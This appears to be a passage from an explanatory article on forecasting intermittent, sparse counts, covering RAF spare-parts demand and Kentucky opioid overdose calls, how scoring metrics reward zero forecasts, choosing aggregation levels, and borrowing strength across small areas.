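Kislinskii and Hameed (2026), in *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?*, tested CatBoost and XGBoost, two gradient-boosting programs like LightGBM, on the 5,000 RAF parts. The programs' inputs were the calendar, demand in the last three months, and recent averages and trends. The paper compared them with other methods, including ADIDA and IMAPA, which forecast from totals over several months. ADIDA totals demand over periods of one length, while IMAPA averages the forecasts from several lengths.

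| Method | RMSSE, 3 months | RMSSE, 12 months | MAE, 3 months | MAE, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.512 | 0.626 | 2.77 | 2.67 |
| TSB | 0.456 | 0.624 | 2.38 | 2.28 |
| ADIDA | 0.466 | 0.601 | 2.42 | 2.31 |
| IMAPA | 0.462 | 0.604 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| XGBoost | 0.952 | 1.268 | 2.56 | 2.53 |
| CatBoost | 0.710 | 0.704 | 2.32 | 1.93 |
| IMAPA with CatBoost | 0.417 | 0.596 | 1.80 | 1.85 |

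CatBoost had the lowest MAE of the single methods over 3 and 12 months, and tied with TSB over 6 months. It was among the worst on RMSSE. The researchers attribute this to a few very large errors, which weigh more heavily when squared.

Their best method was a hybrid that uses IMAPA to forecast the quantity and a CatBoost classifier to forecast whether there will be any demand. Its MAE was 19–25% lower than that of IMAPA alone, and its RMSSE was 10% lower over three months, 3% over six and 1% over 12. If the classifier outputs only yes or no, as the way they tuned it suggests, the hybrid forecasts zero in many more months than IMAPA does, which alone would lower the MAE.

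The comparison did not include a forecast of zero, whose MAE equals average demand. In the earlier test by Babai and colleagues, demand averaged 1.34 units a month over the last four years of these data. If demand in the test months was close to that, forecasting zero would have had a lower MAE than every method in the table, including the hybrid.

Even the gain in RMSSE may come partly from extra zero forecasts. Forecasting the mean minimizes squared error averaged over all parts. Researchers usually take the root for each part before averaging, which changes the best forecast if the test is short. If each part has a 10% chance each month of a demand for 4 units, the true rate is 0.4 units a month. In 73% of three-month tests there is no demand, so forecasting zero gives an RMSE of 0 and forecasting the true rate gives 0.4.

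| Length of test | Average RMSE, zero | Average RMSE, true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 12 months | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Squares averaged first | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Kislinskii and Hameed's results fit this pattern. When they rounded forecasts to whole numbers, which turns every forecast below half a unit into zero, ADIDA's RMSSE fell by 14% over three months and by 4% over 12 months. The hybrid's advantage also shrank as the test got longer. Damato and colleagues averaged over parts in the same way and used 12-month tests for the RAF parts, so the differences of 0.001 among their leading models on those parts are little evidence that one model is better than another.

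### What holds across the scores

In every one of these studies that used absolute error, the forecasts closest to zero do well on it, whether they come from a neural network with hundreds of millions of weights or from no model. TimesFM-3 and CatBoost both lose their lead over the older methods when a different score is used.

Averaging the quantiles is a better-supported improvement, because it improved the ranking of periods on real data in one study and removed the bias on simulated demand in another. It is an easy first step for users of a pretrained model that reports the median, but the nine quantiles leave out the top 10% of outcomes, which can contain most of the demand in a very sparse series.

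The studies agree less about whether a more elaborate model is worth using. Forecasts based on past values did as well as any other method on the simulated demand and nearly as well on the RAF parts, where no method had much to learn from. TWEES and the smoothed negative binomial were clearly better than past values on the Walmart sales, and the classifiers on frozen models ranked grocery sales much better than a weekday pattern did. The Walmart and grocery data had long histories, or thousands of related series from which to learn when events occur.

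## Opioid overdoses in Kentucky: choosing a region and a period

The Kentucky overdose counts in the first section come from Rapid Actionable Data for Opioid Response in Kentucky (RADOR-KY), a project that gathers overdose data for state and local agencies. Ambulance crews record a date and an address for every suspected opioid overdose, so the researchers could count calls by state, county, postal area, census tract, block group or block, and by year, month or week. They had to choose an area and a period before they could forecast.

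*Forecasting Opioid Incidents for Rapid Actionable Data for Opioid Response in Kentucky* (Mullen, Harris and colleagues, 2024) forecasts calls using records from January 2017 to July 2024. The shares of zero counts come from a later version, *Implementation and Assessment of Machine Learning Models for Forecasting Suspected Opioid Overdoses*. The American Medical Informatics Association accepted that version for its 2025 symposium, according to the university's Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence (CAAI).

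### Why counties, districts and months

As reported in the first section, 2.5% of yearly county counts were zero, compared with 23% of monthly counts and 55% of weekly counts. For census blocks, the smallest units, 99% of weekly counts were zero.

*Rapid Actionable Data for Opioid Response in KY* (Rock and Mullen, 2023) suggested forecasting only whether a place would have any call, or how a county would rank among the others. In the team's first experiments, the model forecast almost nothing but zeros for census tracts and smaller areas. Yearly forecasts scored best, but they were mostly ones, because nearly every county has a call at some point in a year. A yes-or-no forecast can be informative only where neither answer is nearly certain. By that standard, the county-week, with 55% zeros, is the best of the four grains above.

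Mullen and colleagues ruled out forecasting for the whole state because a state total doesn't show where to send resources. They ruled out units smaller than counties because these have too few positive counts to show a trend. Counts were still sparse in many counties, so they also tested Kentucky's 15 Area Development Districts, which average eight counties each. The later version of the paper also includes state-level forecasts.

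The researchers chose monthly counts because yearly counts were too broad and weekly counts too sparse, and because much of their other data arrives monthly. They concede that weekly counts might suit some purposes better. For example, a large drug seizure may change the number of overdoses nearby, but the effect may fade within a month. The forecasts run three months ahead because they consider longer ones less useful.

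The number of units doesn't determine how sparse their counts are. In the later version's table, postal areas have more zeros than census tracts, although Kentucky has more tracts. Uneven postal area populations can explain this. The US Census Bureau draws tracts to have roughly similar populations, while postal areas in Ohio have between 12 and 71,189 residents, with a median of 3,899 (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction*).

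Suppose a town of 20,000 people has 20 calls a year, spread evenly over its residents. If the town is divided into five tracts of 4,000 people, each tract has no calls in 72% of months. If it is divided into four postal areas, one with 17,000 people and three with 1,000 each, the average rises to 75%, even though there are fewer areas. The large area has few months without calls, but each small one has no calls in 92% of months.

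### What the errors can show

Mullen and colleagues tested three models: gradient-boosted decision trees, like those in the Walmart contest; N-Linear, a single-layer neural network; and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a much larger network. They trained each model on all the regions at once, and each could use extra data such as police drug seizures, Medicaid claims, prison releases and the weather.

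The researchers divided each region's counts by its highest recorded monthly count to put large and small regions on the same scale. The table shows the RMSE on these scaled counts over the last three months of data, first with only the month and season as extra inputs and then with the best extra data.

| Model | County, basic | County, best | District, basic | District, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
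| Gradient boosting | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.127 |
| N-Linear | 0.189 | 0.171 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.149 | 0.146 |

The district errors are lower in every row, and the researchers recommend districts for the smaller counties and separate forecasts for the larger ones. The scores can't show whether this is good advice, because scaled errors at different levels aren't comparable. If calls arrive at random at a steady rate of 3 a month, the busiest of the study's 91 months will have about 8 calls. A forecaster who knew the true rate would then have a scaled RMSE of √3/8, or about 0.22. At 30 calls a month the figure is about 0.12, and at 300 it is about 0.05. So combining counties can lower the scaled error as much as it did in the study even if the forecasts are no better.

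Scores for single counties are even harder to interpret. They ranged from 0.028 to 0.461, and some of the smallest counties had the lowest errors because the model forecast zero for the whole test and no calls came. Mullen and colleagues warn that such a forecast is useless, since rare events eventually happen. In the imaginary county, about half of all quarters have no calls. If its busiest month on record had two calls, a single call during the test would raise the zero forecast's score from 0 to 0.29.

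The 2024 paper compares its models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats a zero forecast or a historical mean.

The paper's strongest argument for districts may be that extra data improved forecasts more there. Adding drug seizure data lowered N-Linear's error by 5% for counties and 17% for districts, a difference the researchers attribute to seizures being very sparse at county level. But they chose the best extra data using the same three months they used for scoring, and 15 districts over three months provide only 45 outcomes.

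The later work, which CAAI describes, used a more rigorous test. The researchers fitted the models to two years of data and forecast the next three months. They then added the actual counts for those months, refitted the models and forecast the following three, and so on to the end of the records. District forecasts were again generally the best, but the most useful extra data changed from drug seizures and Medicaid claims to Medicaid treatment data, prison data and trends in nearby counties. Prison data had been less effective in the first paper. When the ranking of inputs changes like this between tests, a forecaster shouldn't rely heavily on any of them.

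### The average zero share as a guide

Choosing the finest aggregation level whose average share of zeros is below some limit can mislead. In the Kentucky data, a single Poisson rate that fits the weekly share of zeros predicts far too few months with a zero count.

The first section attributed this to differences between counties, but calls could also cluster in time, so that a county has busy and quiet spells. The yearly figure helps to tell these two explanations apart. The negative binomial distribution from the first section lets rates differ between counties. Fitted to the weekly and monthly shares, it has a mean of 0.85 calls a week and a size parameter of 0.91, which means very large differences between counties.

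| Period | Observed zero share | One rate for all counties | Rates differ between counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 55% | 55% (fitted) | 55% (fitted) |
| Month | 23% | 7% | 23% (fitted) |
| Year | 2.5% | 0% | 2.9% |

The second model came close to the yearly figure without being fitted to it. If short spells of high and low counts caused the extra zeros, they would mostly even out over a year, and almost no county would have a zero count for a whole year. Lasting differences between counties are therefore the better explanation, though spells that last for years would produce the same pattern.

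The counties differ so much that the average describes few of them. In the fitted model, about 13% of counties average fewer than 0.1 calls a week and have no calls in more than 90% of weeks. About 10% average more than two a week and have no calls in fewer than 14% of weeks. If all counties had the same rate, four-week periods would bring the average share of periods without calls below 10%, but the model with differing rates implies that 13-week periods are needed.

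Official counts of overdose deaths vary widely between Kentucky counties. *Kentucky Resident Drug Overdose Deaths, 2020–2024* (Steel, Mirzaian and Daniels, 2026) lists deaths involving fentanyl by county. In 2024, Jefferson County, which contains Louisville, had 269, while 22 counties had none and 57 had between one and four. The report withholds the exact counts for those 57 counties under a state policy that protects privacy. Treating the withheld counts as zeros would raise the share of counties with no deaths from 18% to 66%.

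An average zero share also goes out of date when the visit rate changes. *Kentucky Resident Emergency Department Visits for Nonfatal Drug Overdoses, 2021–2025* (Steel, Mirzaian and Daniels, 2026) reports 6,861 visits for nonfatal opioid overdoses in 2021 and 2,482 in 2025. At the 2021 rate of 163 visits per 100,000 people, a county needs about 17,000 residents to have fewer than 10% of months without a visit. At the 2025 rate of 56, it needs about 49,000, so a county that was large enough for monthly forecasts in 2021 may now be too small.

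### Working through the choice for five counties

It is safer to start from the decision. Suppose a health department serves five imaginary counties and orders naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, once a quarter for a central store. It needs a forecast for the five counties together over the next 13 weeks. Every method must eventually produce that forecast, whatever level of aggregation it uses.

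The next step is to tabulate the mean count and zero share for each county separately. County E is the imaginary county from earlier sections, with 2.6 calls a year. If calls arrive at random at rate λ, the period t needed for a target zero share follows from setting e^(−λt) equal to the target:

t = −ln(target) / λ

At 0.1 calls a week, this gives 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 weeks for a target of 50% and 2.303/0.1 = 23 weeks for a target of 10%. The last two columns round up to the first whole number of weeks at which the share is below the target.

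| County | Calls a week | Empty weeks | Empty months | Empty quarters | Weeks for under 50% | Weeks for under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 0% | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.2 | 82% | 42% | 7% | 4 | 12 |
| D | 0.1 | 90% | 65% | 27% | 7 | 24 |
| E | 0.05 | 95% | 81% | 52% | 14 | 47 |
| All five | 2.85 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The average share of empty weeks across the counties is 68%, which describes none of them well. County A could have a weekly forecast, while county E needs periods of almost a year to bring its share of empty periods below 10%. Counties C, D and E together average 0.35 calls a week, so as a group they need seven-week periods. That suggests forecasting A and B separately and the other three as one unit, which resembles what Mullen and colleagues recommend for Kentucky.

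The 50% target is where a zero forecast stops minimising absolute error, and the 10% target is a convention. Counting over longer periods adds no information about a steady rate, as the Royal Air Force parts data showed, so neither target guarantees a better forecast.

The formula gives only a rough answer when records are short. Two years of records for county D contain about 10 calls, give or take 3, so the estimate of 24 weeks could be anywhere from 18 to 33. If calls cluster in time, the county needs a longer period than the formula gives.

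The same formula can set the size of an area instead of the length of a period. Chen and colleagues looked for the smallest population for which they could usefully forecast opioid deaths in Ohio. Their forecasts for postal areas had a symmetric percentage error of 163%, though zeros inflate that score. They then compared the expected count with its standard deviation, a ratio that equals the square root of the mean for a Poisson count. They settled on 30,000 people and forecast by county and quarter, since 72 of Ohio's 88 counties have at least that many people.

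That threshold depends heavily on the assumed death rate. They assume 4 deaths per 10,000 people a year, which gives one death a month among 30,000 people. They also quote an actual Ohio rate of 19.29 per 100,000 for 2024, less than half the assumed rate. At the Ohio rate, one death a month requires about 62,000 people. An area of 30,000 people would have no deaths in 24% of quarters, and an area would need 48,000 people to bring that share below 10%.

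The health department forecasts calls in the five counties at several aggregation levels, sums the forecasts to five-county quarterly totals, and scores them all at that level. The last eight quarters before the test period had 45, 33, 40, 31, 38, 44, 30 and 35 calls. The four test quarters had 44, 29, 41 and 34.

| Forecast | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
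| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | −37.0 |
| Historical mean | 37.0 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 37.3 | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| Mean of the last four quarters | 36.8 | 38.3 | 34.5 | 37.3 | 6.9 | −0.3 |
| Each county by week, medians | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 12.5 | −11.0 |
| A, B and the group C–E by month, means | 39 | 36 | 38 | 35 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| All five by quarter, smoothed | 37.0 | 39.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 6.9 | +0.4 |

The weekly median is 2 for county A and zero for counties B to E, so the sum of the medians leaves out every call in those four counties. The test rules out both this method and the zero forecast.

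The test doesn't settle the choice among the remaining methods. The monthly method had an RMSE of 4.6 against 6.2 for the historical mean, but its lead may be due to chance. A Poisson count with a mean of 37 has a standard deviation of 6.1, so no method can have an RMSE much below 6.1 in the long run. A forecaster who knew the true rate would score 4.6 or better in about three out of ten such tests. The department should repeat the test over more quarters, as the Kentucky team did, and use the historical mean until another method reliably beats it.

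An order for naloxone also needs a safety margin. If the department wants a 95% chance of having a kit for every call, the Poisson distribution gives 47 kits for the central store. The highest count in the 12 past quarters was close to this, at 45. If each county kept its own store with the same 95% chance, the five would need 35, 11, 5, 3 and 2 kits, or 56 in all. Like medians, the upper quantiles for separate counties don't add up to the one for the whole region, so the department has to decide where to keep the kits before it chooses the area to forecast.

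### Keeping small units and borrowing strength

Combining counties C, D and E produces a single forecast for three places that may be quite different. Partial pooling, also called borrowing strength, instead keeps the counties separate and estimates each one's rate partly from its own record and partly from the other counties' records.

Gudavadze's model for airline routes works it out in full. The gamma distribution of the routes' rates has a shape a and a rate b, so its mean is a/b, and the model estimates a and b from all routes together. If a route has had Y requests over S flights, its estimated rate is

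(a + Y) / (b + S) = w · (Y / S) + (1 − w) · (a / b), where w = S / (b + S)

The weight w on the route's own record grows with the number of flights. In Gudavadze's middle simulation, a is 1.2 and b is 8, for an average of 0.15 requests per flight. After 14 flights, w is 14/22, or 0.64. A route with no requests then has an estimated rate of 1.2/22 = 0.055 instead of zero, and a route with five has 6.2/22 = 0.28 instead of 0.36. About 30% of the routes in this simulation still have no requests after 14 flights, so estimating each route separately would put their demand at exactly zero.

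The study simulated 400 routes, trained on 14 days and tested on the next 28. The table gives results for two average rates. The log score is calculated as in the conflict contest, but without bins and with natural logarithms. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Log score, rate 0.15 | MAE, rate 0.15 | Log score, rate 0.30 | MAE, rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all routes | 0.585 | 0.362 | 0.909 | 0.597 |
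| Separate rate for each route | 0.731 | 0.304 | 0.899 | 0.470 |
| Fixed mild adjustment | 0.530 | 0.324 | 0.774 | 0.483 |
| Borrowing strength | 0.525 | 0.316 | 0.770 | 0.484 |

Separate rates had the best MAE, partly because many of them were zero, but they had a poor log score because a rate of zero makes any later request impossible. Gudavadze replaced the zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid an infinite score, so the size of the gap depends partly on that number. The fixed adjustment, which adds half a request and half a flight to every route, came within 1% of the full method, so most of the gain came from never estimating a rate of exactly zero. The study used no real bookings, and its simulated routes follow the gamma distribution that the model assumes.

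The weight can also be written as w = E / (E + a), where E is the number of events expected in the record of an average unit, so borrowing matters more when E is small relative to a. For the Kentucky counties, a is the fitted size, 0.91, and an average county has about 44 calls a year. After one year, the county's own record has a weight of 98%, so borrowing would hardly change its estimated rate. A census block with calls in 1% of weeks has only about half a call a year on average. If a were also 0.91 for the block, its own record would have a weight of 37% after one year, and most of its estimate would come from other blocks.

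In practice, the model should also allow for population, because a county of 5,000 people shouldn't borrow the call count of a county of 500,000. In *Small Area Forecasting of Opioid-Related Mortality*, Bauer, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for 537 postal areas in Massachusetts. They modelled yearly opioid deaths as Poisson counts with a rate per resident. The models differed in how areas shared information:

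- The first gave each area its own level and all areas a common pattern over time.
- The second let each area follow its own path over time, without regard to which areas are neighbours.
- The third let each area follow its own path but assumed that neighbouring areas are more alike.

For each year from 2016 to 2019, they fitted the models to data up to the previous year and forecast that year. The third model had the lowest RMSE in all four years. In 2019 its RMSE was 2.19, compared with 2.38 for the first model and 2.57 for the second. Adding income, education and other characteristics of the areas lowered its RMSE only to 2.18, probably because deaths in neighbouring areas already carried much of the same information.

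The Poisson limit on the RMSE is the square root of the average count, however much the areas differ. Massachusetts had 1,912 deaths in 2019, or 3.56 per postal area, which gives a limit of 1.89. Forecasting zero for every area would have given an RMSE of at least 3.56. The best model was therefore fairly close to the limit, even with so few deaths per area. The researchers kept the areas small and aggregated only in time, using a whole year as the period.

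They conclude that forecasts were better for urban than for rural areas. In 2019, however, the RMSE was higher for urban areas (2.46) than for rural ones (1.15), because rural areas have fewer deaths. Their conclusion fits better with the results from sorting areas into five equal groups by number of deaths, where the third model put 61% of urban areas in the right group but only 37% of rural ones. Guessing would get 20% right.

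Good forecasts for small areas can still add up to a poor total. The paper also reports a "mean absolute difference", which was 0.00 for the third model in 2019. The model's RMSE was 2.19, so this can't be an average of absolute errors and is almost certainly the size of the average signed error. In 2016 it was 0.67 deaths per area, or about 360 deaths across the state. When the death rate shifts across the whole state, borrowing information from neighbouring areas can't correct the error they share.

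Chen and colleagues combined the two approaches. They joined neighbouring postal areas at random into artificial areas above a minimum population and trained part of their model on those. A second network then linked each county to its neighbours and to earlier quarters. The full model's symmetric percentage error was 15.7% lower than that of existing methods. The smallest counties still had much larger percentage errors than the rest.

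Borrowing can also make forecasts too low in the places that matter most, where the rate really is high. Suppose neighbourhoods average 0.5 calls a year with a equal to 0.9, and one neighbourhood has four calls in its first year of records. Its estimated rate is (0.9 + 4) / (1.8 + 1), or 1.75 a year. This is much better than forecasting four if the four calls were bad luck, but it is less than half the true rate if a new drug supply has reached the neighbourhood and the rate really is four.

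### What the totals hide from local responders

An outreach team needs to know about a burst of overdoses within hours, and a monthly count may not show it at all. In a county that averages one overdose call a week, or about 4.3 a month, three calls on the same day would happen by chance only about once in six years, so they suggest a dangerous batch of drugs. If the rest of the month is normal, the monthly total is about 7, and a total of 7 or more happens by chance in about 15% of months.

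Many agencies therefore watch daily counts through a national mapping program that emails them when suspected overdoses of any kind pass a threshold. The West Virginia Office of Drug Control Policy's *Spike Alerts* (2026) include some Kentucky counties. Between 4 and 30 June, Daviess County triggered eight alerts, each for three or four overdoses within 24 hours. Thresholds vary by county, and Fayette County, which contains Lexington, needed seven or eight overdoses to trigger an alert. The alerts work for single counties and days, where forecasting a count would be hopeless, because they respond to overdoses that have already happened.

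Totals over large areas can also hide local changes that run against the trend. Fentanyl deaths fell by 34% in Jefferson County between 2023 and 2024 but rose from 9 to 14 in Harlan County. A statewide forecast would not reveal such a rise, but the county's own counts are weak evidence that the underlying rate rose, because the difference between two Poisson counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 4.8. A health officer in Harlan County has reason to check other information, such as toxicology results or reports from ambulance crews, before concluding that deaths are becoming more frequent.

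Some local decisions require only a ranking, one of the options Rock and Mullen suggested. A Rhode Island project ranks census block groups by their risk of fatal overdoses over the next six months, and outreach organisations use the results to decide where to hand out naloxone. According to the evaluation *Sometimes I’m interested in seeing a fuller story to tell with numbers*, the top 20% of neighbourhoods consistently contain at least 40% of the overdoses, at least twice the share expected from a random choice, though up to 60% still happen elsewhere.

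Kentucky's public dashboard shows overdose data by county, and its advanced version can forecast overdoses and look for emerging hotspots. The models learn from new data every month. In April 2026, the University of Kentucky still described data for the Area Development Districts as a planned addition, although the forecasting study had recommended forecasting by district for the smaller counties.
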